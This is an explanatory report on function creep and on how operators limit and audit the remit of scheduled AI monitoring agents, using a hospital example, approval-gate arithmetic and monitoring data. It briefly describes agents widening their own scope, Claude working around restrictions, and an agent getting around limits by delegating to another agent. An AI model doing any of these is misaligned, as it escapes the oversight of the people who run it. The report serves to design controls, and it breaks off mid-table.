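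The programme had widened by then. A 2017 policy document stated that agents might hide cameras for a set period and remove them when an investigation ended. In October 2025 an AP photographer visited more than two dozen sites in Arizona where the agency had sought permits, and found most of the hidden equipment still in place. In 2020 the agency gained permission to use private companies' systems. For a time, it could use at least 1,600 Flock readers in 22 states. Flock said it had paused its pilot programmes with the agency "for now".

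Customs and Border Protection, which runs the Border Patrol, replied that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework", federal law and the Constitution govern its use of plate readers. It declined to give operational details, citing national security.

We don't have good evidence on how well the pattern searches work. One former agent told AP that the programme in California found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official elsewhere knew of no successes from plate patterns alone. The deputy who searched Schott's car said afterwards that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

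A high success rate would be hard to achieve when so few drivers are smugglers. Suppose one driver in 10,000 is smuggling, and the software flags 90% of smugglers and only 1% of everyone else. Out of a million drivers, it flags 90 smugglers and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the flagged drivers are smugglers. For 85% of them to be smugglers, the software could flag only about one innocent driver in 63,000. An experienced agent who picks the best cases from a long list of flags might do well, but that would be evidence of the agent's judgement more than of the software's accuracy.

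Pattern flagging also makes it hard to say what the operator approved. Suppose the hospital allows its agent to report "unusual behaviour" in suppliers' remote connections. That single category could cover an engineer who logs in at 3 a.m. because of an outage, one who has moved abroad and one who has started to work part-time. A person approved the method, but nobody decided that the hospital should monitor engineers' working hours. When the agent flags a new type of pattern in people's behaviour, the team should treat it as a proposed category and decide whether it wants such reports.

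### A watch list with published rules

Live facial recognition in London works much like a hotlist. Cameras scan the faces of people who walk past, and software compares them with a watch list, which police generally compile from custody photos of wanted people, according to Statewatch. Unlike in the Border Patrol's programme, officers choose whom to look for before the scanning begins, under a policy that the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, publishes and reviews annually. The force expected to publish an updated version by March 2026 and kept the existing one in effect during the review.

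Publishing the rules gave critics a specific policy to challenge. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, sued after the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system mistook him for his brother, who was on a watch list, as the law firm CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* explains. Officers held Thompson for 30 minutes and demanded his fingerprints even though he had shown them identity documents, South East Londoner reported. He and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over when, where and against whom to use the cameras. The High Court rejected their argument in April 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*.

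The Metropolitan Police's deployments led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reported that courts were seeking 549 of these people and the force itself was seeking 347. Big Brother Watch (2025) counters that the cameras scanned more than three million people that year, or about one arrest per 3,100 scans. Essex Police made 117 arrests from 2.2 million scans in 2024 and 2025, or one per 18,800. These ratios don't measure how many of the wanted people the police could have found in another way.

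The share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, but 80% of the people wrongly flagged in the last year were Black. At that rate, a thousand alerts would contain only five or six errors, so the 80% figure is probably based on few people and imprecise. The disparity is still a good reason to investigate, and outsiders know to ask about it because the force published the breakdown.

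Publication hasn't stopped the use from widening. From October 2025 to March 2026 the force tested fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, instead of its usual vans. It reported more than 170 arrests and a 10.5% fall in local crime from a year earlier, though that comparison can't show that the cameras caused the fall. In May 2026 the police used the technology at a protest for the first time. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026) calls for the force to stop using the technology immediately and argues that nobody can judge its value without knowing its cost.

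The British government responded in November with plans for new laws and an independent watchdog, set out in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics supports the plans but wants legislators to define the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). London's rules are therefore better evidence that publishing rules lets people see and contest an expansion than that it prevents one.

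### The legal test for a new purpose

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses function creep directly. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. This rule, which lawyers call purpose limitation, applies to any information about an identifiable person, including a name in a work email.

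A new purpose can still be compatible with the old one. Unless the person has consented or a suitable law permits the new use, Article 6(4) requires the organisation to consider five things: the link between the purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for people, and safeguards such as encryption. The UK has since moved this test, with much the same factors, to a new article in its own version of the regulation.

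The rule has limits because it isn't always clear what counts as incompatible, and police and intelligence agencies can often override the principle on security grounds, as Kornweitz points out in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*. Kornweitz also argues that function creep is normal, because companies build these systems so that customers can repurpose them. The history of plate readers fits that description well. But this seems to me a reason to check purposes regularly, as Koops also recommends, rather than to give up on stating them.

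A vague purpose would make the test useless. The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), discussed this problem in a report on AI agents published on January 8, 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). In the report's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO warns that organisations may define purposes too broadly in order to cover everything an agent might do. It also warns that future agents may seek out new personal information, reuse data collected for another reason, or infer sensitive facts that their task doesn't require. The organisation remains responsible in each case. It must have a justifiable reason for giving an agent access to personal information, beyond the possibility that the information might be useful later.

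Some of the people the ICO consulted objected that agents learn and perform better when they can see more context. Others suggested that users could open access gradually as an agent proves reliable. That is sensible for a task such as reading more of the suppliers' bulletins. But a good record doesn't settle whether the agent may use personal data for a new purpose, because the people in the data have the same rights no matter how accurate the agent is.

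### A metric about named people

Suppose the hospital is in the EU, and its agent notices that outages last longer when certain support engineers at a supplier handle them. It proposes measuring the average time each named engineer takes to resolve the hospital's tickets. The agent already reads the tickets, so this needs no new source or permission. The table applies the five factors to this proposal.

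| Factor | The proposed metric |
|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Both concern software support, but staff wrote the tickets to get faults fixed, not to rate people |
| Context | The engineers work for another company and probably don't expect a customer to score them |
| Type of data | Ordinary work records, unless the agent starts to infer illness or other sensitive facts from slow replies |
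| Possible consequences | A complaint from the hospital could affect an engineer's job |
| Safeguards | The hospital could remove the names and report one average per supplier |

I think the metric would probably fail, though a lawyer could argue that checking the quality of support is close enough to the original purpose. The last row shows a way to avoid that argument. The GDPR also requires an organisation to use only the personal data it needs, and an average for the whole supplier would give the IT team almost the same warning without rating anyone.

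If the agent instead searched the web for news that particular engineers had left, the hospital would be collecting new personal data and would need a purpose and a legal basis for doing so. It would normally also have to tell the engineers within a month, unless an exception applied, such as when contacting people would take disproportionate effort. An agent that added such a search overnight would start collecting data before anyone at the hospital had considered these requirements.

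The hospital may also need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of what it plans to do with personal data, whether that is necessary, how it could harm people and how to reduce the risk. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk. Under guidelines from European regulators, a use that shows two of nine warning signs usually needs an assessment. The named-engineer metric arguably shows three, since it scores people, monitors them systematically and uses new technology.

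If the hospital has already done an assessment, it must review that assessment at least when the risk changes. The number of new metrics is a poor guide to whether the risk has changed. Adding ten metrics about unpatched software may not change the risk to people, but adding one that includes names creates a risk the original assessment did not cover. New recipients can also change the risk, as can a model update that leads the agent to draw new conclusions about people from the same tickets.

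Kornweitz describes a proposal by the legal scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou to build this check into police software. The software would pause when a new use might be incompatible and wait for a person to assess it. Kornweitz objects that a pause can harm people who need the system to keep working, such as someone waiting for official documents. The hospital can mostly avoid this problem by pausing only the new metric. Its agent would still report critical security flaws every morning while the team and the privacy officer decided whether it should measure the engineers.

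## Which changes should wait for a person

Pausing one doubtful metric does the hospital little harm, but pausing every change would take up staff time and delay useful additions. The team therefore has to decide how much freedom to give the agent for each kind of change, and requiring approval is only one option.

### From no change to free change

An operator has six main options. The table orders them from least to most freedom and shows what happens when the agent tries to add a metric.

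| Option | What happens to the new metric |
|---|---|
| No change | The agent keeps to its existing list. |
| Propose only | The agent describes the metric, and nothing changes unless a person edits the remit. |
| Change after approval | The agent prepares the edit, which takes effect when a person accepts it. |
| Pre-authorised range | The agent adds the metric at once if it falls within limits that a person set in advance. |
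| Notice and veto | The agent announces the metric and adds it after a set period unless someone objects. |
| Free change | The agent adds the metric at once, whatever it is. |

Hermes Agent doesn't let its scheduled runs create new jobs. PostHog's custom scouts can propose edits when their own instructions mislead them. According to PostHog, a scout saves the suggestion in memory and sends it to the team's inbox if later runs confirm it, or if a single failure used most of a run's budget or led to a wrong finding. PostHog always marks these reports as needing human input and logs each one as an event, so a team can count how often its scouts propose changes.

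The high bar limits the number of proposals, but it suits repairs better than expansions, because a scout that has noticed a new kind of problem may have no failed run to cite as evidence.

Approving a change is convenient because it takes less effort than applying a proposal by hand. But one careless click can let a bad change through, whereas someone who has to edit the instructions has to read them. OpenAI's Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need the user's approval, according to Ortiz, and ChatGPT's scheduled tasks may pause for approval too. PostHog's chat assistant asks before it saves guidance for a scout and shows the exact text. That is a good design for remits too, because the person approves the words that later runs will read, not just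 a summary.

Southern (2026) explained in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that Dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, but only with read-only tools. This is a pre-authorised range based on the type of tool. It makes sense for a personal assistant, whose worst mistakes usually come from sending or deleting something. It protects a monitoring agent's operator less, because the hospital's agent could start reading patients' messages without leaving read-only mode. Read-only tools can also leak information. For example, a web search that combines the hospital's name with an unpatched product reveals the weakness to the search company.

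Glean, which sells workplace search and AI agents, lets administrators choose which tools may change data without confirmation during scheduled runs (*Security Best Practices for Scheduled Triggers Agents*). Every other tool that changes data either needs confirmation or doesn't work in the background. Glean also recommends limiting the number of items changed per run and specifying exact destinations, such as one Slack channel or one folder. It warns against destinations like "all email addresses in the thread" because anyone who joins the thread could become a recipient.

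Glean keeps a scheduled agent running after routine edits, such as rewording the description of an input field, but switches it off after certain configuration changes until each subscriber reactivates it. The hospital could similarly treat its approval as covering one version of the remit, so that adding a source or recipient would suspend the affected part until someone approved the addition.

A veto period treats silence as consent. PostHog uses one to turn scouts off. If nobody acts on a scout's established reports, PostHog warns the team and pauses the scout a week later unless someone engages with its reports. A scout that rarely finds anything is flagged but keeps running, because it may be working correctly. Silence is reasonable evidence that nobody wants a report they have been ignoring, but it is poor evidence that they want the agent to watch something new, since people who ignore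 the reports will probably ignore the notices too.

One agent can use several of these options. PostHog recommends letting scouts that maintain dashboards or alerts make small, verified fixes, up to a set number per run. If a change would drop data or alter what something means, the scout should instead give a person the exact change to make.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The companies that build the models also train them to respect limits. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contained a rule that could almost serve as a policy for remits. It required the agent and the user to share a clear "scope of autonomy", covering which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. If a broader scope would substantially improve the results, the agent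 should tell the user and seek approval. OpenAI allowed no exceptions, even when an action outside the scope seemed to be in the user's best interest.

Under that rule, the hospital's agent could tell the team that a supplier seemed to be in financial trouble, but it couldn't start following suppliers' finances. It would also need explicit authorisation to modify itself or to create other agents, which would have to work within the same scope.

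OpenAI also required every scope to have a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. This helps limit mission drift. If the hospital's remit expired every three months, the team would have to look at the whole list and not just the latest addition.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) compared the new text with the August version. A new rule requires models to cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct or stop them, and no user or developer can override it. Users can now explicitly override the rule on limiting side effects, but an agent now needs explicit and specific permission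 for side effects that burden the user far more than the request implies, or that affect other people in ways social norms wouldn't accept.

"Explicit and specific" is a good standard for operators as well. OpenClaw once suggested a line telling the agent to replace a stale checklist with a better one, which was explicit but hardly specific. The instruction "Add up to five metrics about security flaws, using the sources already listed" is both. The revision also requires models to distinguish what a user told them from what they inferred, which would help with notes such as "the team cares about finances".

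Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regretted the lower status of the side-effects rule but found the new document similar to the old one in practice. He also noted a new instruction that models should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. A scout that couldn't edit its own instructions would break this rule if it asked another scout to edit them.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character. The two companies want much the same thing on scope. Anthropic wants Claude to behave like a conscientious professional, which includes staying within what people have asked and authorised it to do. The constitution also acknowledges that waiting for a person can take a lot of time during long tasks. It suggests that Claude look for ways to reduce these delays, for example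 by asking a question while it carries on with other work, or by making choices that people can see and reverse. It recommends particular caution just before a potentially destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the time.

OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue even the company's goal, benefiting humanity, on their own initiative. Similarly, the hospital's agent can use "early warning of trouble" to interpret an unclear instruction, but not to give itself a new one.

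These documents influence training but don't enforce anything. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Claude worked around restrictions in several of the 2026 incidents. A well-trained model will probably ask for approval more often when it should, but an operator who needs it to ask every time has to enforce that in software.

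### How carefully people approve changes

Someone still has to read the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. OpenAI gave the same reason for not making scopes too narrow, since repeated requests about trivial actions can teach people to accept everything.

Most of the data comes from Claude Code. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful reader might approve just as many.

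Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it presented a dangerous command as a routine request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught it, according to the software site Hyrax. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue clearly matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because about 83% of people missed the command even early in the session. They may not have recognised the danger, or they may have trusted the agent. So sending fewer requests won't by itself make the hospital's review reliable. Each request also has to make the problem visible, for instance by naming a new source's owner and listing what else the agent could read there.

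There is some evidence that people review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Part of the difference may be that people disagree with plans more often, since there are many ways to write a program. Still, the gap suggests that people engage when they can see what the agent intends to do. A remit change is more like a plan than a single command. The hospital's agent might make two proposals a month, too few to cause much fatigue, and the team could read each one next to the current remit.

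The team can measure how often reviewers catch bad proposals by occasionally adding one to the queue on purpose, such as a proposal to add a recipient outside the hospital. The system would block the change even if someone approved it. If reviewers approve three of five such proposals, the team knows that its approval step offers little protection.

### Automated reviewers

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most Claude Code users. In this mode, a second model examines the agent's actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. Anthropic also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, though teams that choose it may already differ from those that don't.

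If the person and the automated check make mistakes independently, adding a typical person's review would raise the catch rate only from 89% to about 90.5%. People would have to do much better than they did in the test for the second check to be worth their time.

The automated reviewer is good at recognising dangerous commands, but bad expansions of remit are harder to recognise. A command that deletes a database looks wrong almost anywhere, while a request to follow suppliers' finances looks reasonable even if it isn't what the team wants. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that its reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the reviewer lacks context about the user's systems. Both conditions are common in decisions about a remit.

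Earlier figures also varied. On real traffic, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of the actions in which the agent overstepped, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate, partly because the system did not monitor file edits. That gap would matter for a monitoring agent, which can expand its remit by editing a notes file. Anthropic cautioned that auto mode was not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

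I would use an automated reviewer to decide which changes a person needs to see. It can check whether a proposal involves a new website, a recipient outside the team or a field that contains people's names. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all the code he writes himself, but switches back to approving each action by hand when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. The hospital could similarly use automated review for changes that affect only the team's own report and send changes that affect anyone else to a person.

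### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical device regulators have already had to decide how much a product may change after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a significantly altered device. Because manufacturers may want to retrain AI software several times a year, they can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application.

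In its final guidance of December 2024, the FDA recommended three parts for such a plan: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The device has to keep its intended use throughout.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives an example close to monitoring. Software in an intensive care unit raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans in advance to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms without missing more real problems, and the FDA would not need to review that change again. Suppose the manufacturer then finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead. This could be very valuable to patients, but the manufacturer would have to return to the FDA because it is a new claim outside the plan.

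The European Union's AI Act uses similar logic for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices and some software for managing workers. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements, and they need a new one after a "substantial modification". An unplanned change is substantial if it affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

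Neither set of rules would normally apply to an agent that watches software suppliers, but adding one metric could change that in Europe. The Act treats systems that evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, and an organisation that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on a provider's legal duties. If the hospital's agent began to rate named engineers, a lawyer would have to consider whether the hospital had taken on those duties, even though the engineers work for another company.

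The three parts of an FDA plan would also work as a short document for the hospital:

- **Planned changes:** the agent may add up to five metrics a quarter, within its existing categories and sources, provided that none of them measures a named person. It may run up to twice a day.
- **Protocol:** the agent calculates each new metric for two weeks before reporting it, records why it wants the metric, and keeps the previous version of the remit so that the team can restore it.
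- **Expected effects:** the new metrics together should add no more than five minutes to the time the team spends on the report each day. If they add more, the agent loses this permission until the team has reviewed them.

A device manufacturer can test a retrained algorithm on stored patient records with known outcomes, but the hospital may wait years for enough incidents to judge a new metric. The hospital should therefore define the agent's range by limits that software can check immediately, such as the number of metrics, the list of websites and the number of runs. "Any metric that improves early warning" would describe the goal better, but nobody could check whether a metric met that standard on the day the agent added it.

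### When an approval gate pays

An approval gate is worth having when the harm it prevents is greater than the burden of reviewing and waiting. The rule below is a rough estimate made for this report, not a published method. It applies to one proposed change and measures both the harm and the burden in minutes of the team's time.

- p is the chance that the change is bad.
- r is the share of bad changes that reviewers catch.
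- h is the harm a bad change does each day.
- T is the number of days until someone would otherwise notice the problem.
- b is the benefit of a good change each day.
- D is the number of days that approval takes.
- c is the cost of reviewing the change.

Without a gate, a bad change does harm h for T days, or h·T in total. The gate prevents this only if the change is bad and the reviewer catches it, so the expected saving is r·p·h·T. On the other side, the change is good with probability 1 − p, and the team then loses its benefit for D days. The team also spends c on the review whether the change is good or bad. The gate therefore pays when

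r·p·h·T > (1 − p)·b·D + c.

Suppose one change in ten is bad (p = 0.1) and reviewers catch 60% of the bad ones (r = 0.6). A bad change wastes 50 minutes a day across the team, a good one saves 10 minutes a day, approval takes two days, and a review takes five minutes. The left side is 0.1 × 0.6 × 50, or 3 minutes, for each day the problem would go unnoticed. The right side is 0.9 × 10 × 2 + 5, or 23 minutes. If the team would take 30 days to notice the problem, the gate saves 90 minutes and loses 23. If the team would notice the next day, the gate saves only 3 minutes and still loses 23. The two sides are equal at about eight days.

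The result depends heavily on r. If the team caught bad changes at the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's test, the gate would save about 20 minutes at T = 30, which is less time than it takes. A gate that people click through can therefore be worse than no gate, even before considering the false confidence it creates.

Faster decisions also help. If the team answered within six hours, the expected loss from waiting would fall from 23 minutes to about 7, and the gate would be worthwhile whenever the problem would go unnoticed for more than two and a half days. An operator can also shorten T by making changes easier to spot, so that fewer gates are needed.

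The formula assumes that reviewers never reject a good change, but they sometimes will. In the same example, suppose they wrongly reject 5% of good changes, each of which would have helped for a year. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 × 365, or about 164 minutes, which is more than the gate saves. If the agent may propose the change again after a month, the loss falls to about 14 minutes, and at T = 30 the gate still saves more than that. Rejections should therefore expire, unless the team rejected the change because it was unlawful or invaded someone's privacy.

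The rule also applies to one change at a time, so 50 small additions can each pass and together overwhelm the report. The range therefore needs an overall limit too, which could be a simple maximum or an error budget such as alpha-investing.

### When harm can't be undone

The left side of the rule is for harm that builds up day by day until someone notices. But some harm happens all at once. If the agent emails the hospital's list of unpatched flaws to an outside company, the hospital can't take the list back, even if someone notices within an hour. T doesn't matter in such cases, so a single amount of harm, H, replaces h·T.

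Even with H in the formula, the answer depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well. Suppose the harm from the leak equals 100,000 minutes of work, roughly what one person does in a year. With r at 0.6, the gate saves an average of 60 minutes if the chance of such a mistake is one in 1,000, but only 6 minutes if it is one in 10,000. The gate takes about 25 minutes, so it is worth having only in the first case. The hospital would need to watch thousands of changes to tell these two probabilities apart, and it will see perhaps a few dozen.

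Irreversible changes should always wait for a person, as a fixed rule rather than the result of a calculation. Review isn't enough for the worst of these changes, because a reviewer who catches 60% of bad changes still lets 40% through. The hospital should block the worst ones in software and have a person carry out any exceptions.

An undo button doesn't always make a change reversible. PostHog notes that people can restore most things a scout deletes, but not alerts or data-quality checks. An agent can delete its notes about a patient's message, but it can't undo having read the message and sent the text to an outside company's model.

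### Six changes to the hospital's remit

The table applies the rule to six changes the hospital's agent might make. It uses r = 0.6, D = 2 and c = 5 throughout. The other numbers are guesses, chosen to show how the rule works, and a real team should replace them with its own.

| Proposed change | p | h | T | b | Gate saves | Gate costs | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run at noon as well as at six | 10% | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 14 | Pre-authorised range |
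| Count medium-severity flaws | 30% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 12 | Pre-authorised range |
| Read a public user forum every day | 20% | 20 | 30 | 10 | 72 | 21 | Approval |
| Follow the suppliers' finances | 40% | 20 | 60 | 5 | 288 | 11 | Approval |
| Time how long each named engineer takes | – | – | – | – | – | – | Propose only |
| Send the report to the suppliers | – | – | – | – | – | – | No change |

The noon run is an easy case, because the worst likely result is a slightly higher bill and software can enforce a maximum of two runs a day. Counting medium-severity flaws is a closer call. The count appears in the email every morning, so I assumed the team would notice within five days if it was useless. If noticing took seven days, requiring approval would be just about worthwhile. I would let the agent add the count and mark it as new in the report, so that the team judges it soon.

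The forum is more doubtful because anyone can post there, including people who want to influence the agent, and the team may take weeks to realise that the posts are misleading. The network settings should block the forum until someone approves it. This decision depends on careful reviewers, though. If they caught only 13.6% of problems, the approval step would save only 16 minutes and take 21.

The case for a gate on supplier finances is much stronger, and the gate would save more time than it took even with careless reviewers (65 minutes against 11). Each piece of financial news looks relevant, so the team could take months to realise that finances were crowding out security flaws. While the change waited for approval, the agent could still report that a supplier was closing down if this appeared in the supplier's own bulletins, because a closure affects end-of-support dates, which the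 agent already tracks.

I left the last two rows blank because the rule doesn't fit them. Timing named engineers might save the team some minutes, but the harm would fall on people outside the hospital who have no say in the decision, and purpose limitation may also forbid it. The agent may explain why it thinks the metric would help. The privacy officer then decides, and if the officer approves, a person edits the remit.

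The agent should not be able to add suppliers as recipients. The hospital can lock the recipient list in its email settings, much as Glean recommends exact destinations, and a team member can write to a supplier when needed.

The rule also applies to changes that make the agent do less. Suppose the agent proposes to stop reporting outages shorter than ten minutes. This would save the team some reading, but if the short outages are early signs of a larger failure, the team may not find out for six months because the reports would no longer include them. With p at 20%, h at 10, b at 5 and T at 180 days, the gate saves 216 minutes and takes 13, so this change should also wait for a person.

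## How operators notice that the remit has changed

The gate rule depends heavily on T, the number of days before someone notices a bad change, and an operator can do a lot to shorten T. The system has to record the change and show it to a person, who has to read the record, understand it and be able to reverse the change. If any of these steps fails, the change stays in place. NSA's written procedures described its alert list well enough for a careful reader to spot the problem, but the mistake still lasted more than two years.

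### Recording the change

The basic tool is versioned settings. Whenever anyone changes the remit, software saves the whole remit as a new numbered version and keeps the old ones. A line-by-line comparison, which programmers call a diff, then marks removed lines with a minus sign and new lines with a plus sign:

```
  Remit, version 14 compared with version 15

  Sources
    suppliers' status pages
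    help-desk tickets
+   public user forum, read daily
  Thresholds
-   report a critical flaw left open for 7 days
+   report a critical flaw left open for 14 days
```

Operators who compare the new version of the remit with the old one can see in a few seconds that the agent has gained a source and will report some flaws a week later than before. If they read only the full remit, the new threshold would be easy to miss because the line still looks normal. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that versions also let people link a report to the exact settings that produced it and go back to an earlier version when a change fails.

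*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) extends this to everything an agent has permission to do. A structured file lists the agent's tools, data, memory, credentials and approval rules, and a program compares one version of the file with the next. Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents this way and made 33 random changes, such as adding a tool, removing an approval gate or switching off logging. The program identified the type of every change. This was a fairly easy test, because they made the changes in the same file that the program reads. If the hospital's agent starts to interpret "trouble with the software" more broadly, the file stays the same and the program detects no change.

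The record of a change also has to identify the agent that made it. PostHog's log lists a scout's edits under its owner's name, so the operator has to match automated edits to the times when the scout was running, as the manual suggests. If two of the owner's scouts were running at once, the operator can't tell from the timing which one made the edit. PostHog also logs each new write permission, but those entries won't show a check that a scout adds through its memory.

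OpenClaw's log of administrative requests is closer to what an operator needs, because it records the run that made each request, the operation and whether it succeeded. The hospital should also log the agent's reason and the remit version before and after each change. It should store these with the remit, because OpenClaw keeps the history of finished runs for only seven days.

### Comparing what the agent read with what it may read

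Operators need a record of an agent's activity to see what it did, because its settings show only what it is allowed to do. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder that captures network traffic, so operators don't have to rely on the agent's own logs. The recorder also seals the record cryptographically, since a log is poor evidence if anyone can edit it.

The hospital could use such a record for a simple check after each run. Let A be the set of sources the team has authorised and R the set the agent actually read. Software then makes two lists:

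- **R minus A** contains sources the agent read without authorisation, so the remit has widened.
- **A minus R** contains authorised sources the agent didn't read, so the remit has narrowed.

If the agent reads four of its five usual sources and a new forum, the list of skipped sources and the list of added sources each have one entry. A plain count would still show five sources.

When many kinds of data share one network address, the record has to include the tables and fields that the agent queried as well as the address. Scouts read a customer's data through PostHog's own connection, so the traffic could look much the same whether a scout queried page views or patients' messages. The team also has to compare the metrics the agent calculates with the metrics in the remit, because the agent can find a new use for data it already reads. For example, it could start to time named engineers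 using only the help-desk tickets it already has.

Something other than the agent should make these comparisons. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for programmers that uses a separate conversation with the model to check whether a coding agent followed each of its saved notes. The tool labels each result as coming from this check or from the agent's own account. Nine developers tried it on their own projects for a week. One left the agent working and returned to find that the check had flagged a note the agent hadn't followed, which the developer said they would previously have missed. The check uses the same model as the agent, so it may make some of the same mistakes, whereas comparing two lists of sources doesn't require a model.

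### Why a quiet agent is hard to judge

If an agent sends no email, its operator learns nothing about what it watched. Suppose the hospital's agent stops reading the suppliers' status pages, so it finds fewer outages and stops sending email. Or suppose it starts reading patients' messages every morning, finds nothing in them about software, and sends no email. Both cases look to the team like a week without problems.

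A narrow task can make this worse. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how a specific task causes models to leave out safety-critical signals they could otherwise report. It predicts that people who have come to trust such a model won't notice what is missing.

Some products can also drop the message in which an agent discloses a change. In OpenClaw's July design, an agent with nothing to report replied HEARTBEAT_OK, and the software dropped the whole reply if the rest of it was no longer than 300 characters. If an agent had added "I have also started to check the user forum", the operator would not have received the message, although the transcript might still have contained it.

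In OpenClaw's current design, an agent replies NO_REPLY when it has nothing to show. OpenClaw records why it sent no message but raises no alert. The agent can also save a result to the job's history without sending anything, according to OpenClaw's migration guide. This is better than discarding the reply, but the operator still has to open the history within seven days to see the result.

PostHog lets a customer write a query so that a scheduled scout runs only if the query finds something new. If the query fails, the scout runs anyway, which is a sensible default. But a skipped run leaves no record, so a query that is too narrow can stop a scout from watching while its settings still show it as switched on. Agents can change this query too. PostHog's manual gives an extra condition that forces a run at least once a week, and I would make it compulsory for any scout that watches for rare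 problems.

PostHog's inactivity rules don't solve this, because they measure whether people use a scout's reports. A scout that has drifted into gossip about suppliers may have plenty of readers, so it keeps running. A scout that has stopped reading half its sources will probably be quiet, and PostHog only flags quiet scouts. Switching a scout back on after an inactivity pause also exempts it from later inactivity checks, so someone who does this for a one-week project may remove the safeguard without realising it.

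A better remedy is to state the remit in every report, and to send a report even when there are no findings. The hospital's statement could be a single line: "Remit version 14, unchanged since May 1. Read 5 of 5 sources and calculated 20 of 20 metrics. Nothing to report." If the agent stopped reading the status pages, the line would change to "4 of 5", and if the run crashed, no email would arrive. Ordinary software should write the line from the run's records, since a model that has misread its remit will probably misdescribe it too. The team would get more emails, but each of the added ones would take seconds to read.

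### How often people notice

Studies of AI assistants' memory give some idea of how much users have to keep track of. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users who had donated their data. ChatGPT had saved most of the entries without being asked, as they found no request from the user to remember anything for 96% of them. They searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have missed requests in other words, and they didn't measure whether users knew about the entries.

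An operator who checks an agent's visible notes may not see everything it has stored. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five commercial assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, by giving them invented personal details. On average, the memory that users could view contained about 20% fewer of these details than the assistants had stored.

People also rarely look at what an agent has stored in its memory. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 developers who regularly used coding agents, and ten of them typically checked the agent's memory only when results went wrong. One developer opened the memory during the interview and found more than a thousand lines.

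The researchers then ran an experiment with 132 people, who each spent about two hours building two web applications with the same coding agent. In one group, the agent updated its memory automatically and people could read a summary. In the second, people and the agent shared an editable text file. The third used MemoSync, which showed proposed changes to the memory, asked people to approve them, and listed the notes it planned to use.

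| Group | Average number of checks | Accuracy about what the agent had stored |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic memory with a summary | 7.3 | 87.1% |
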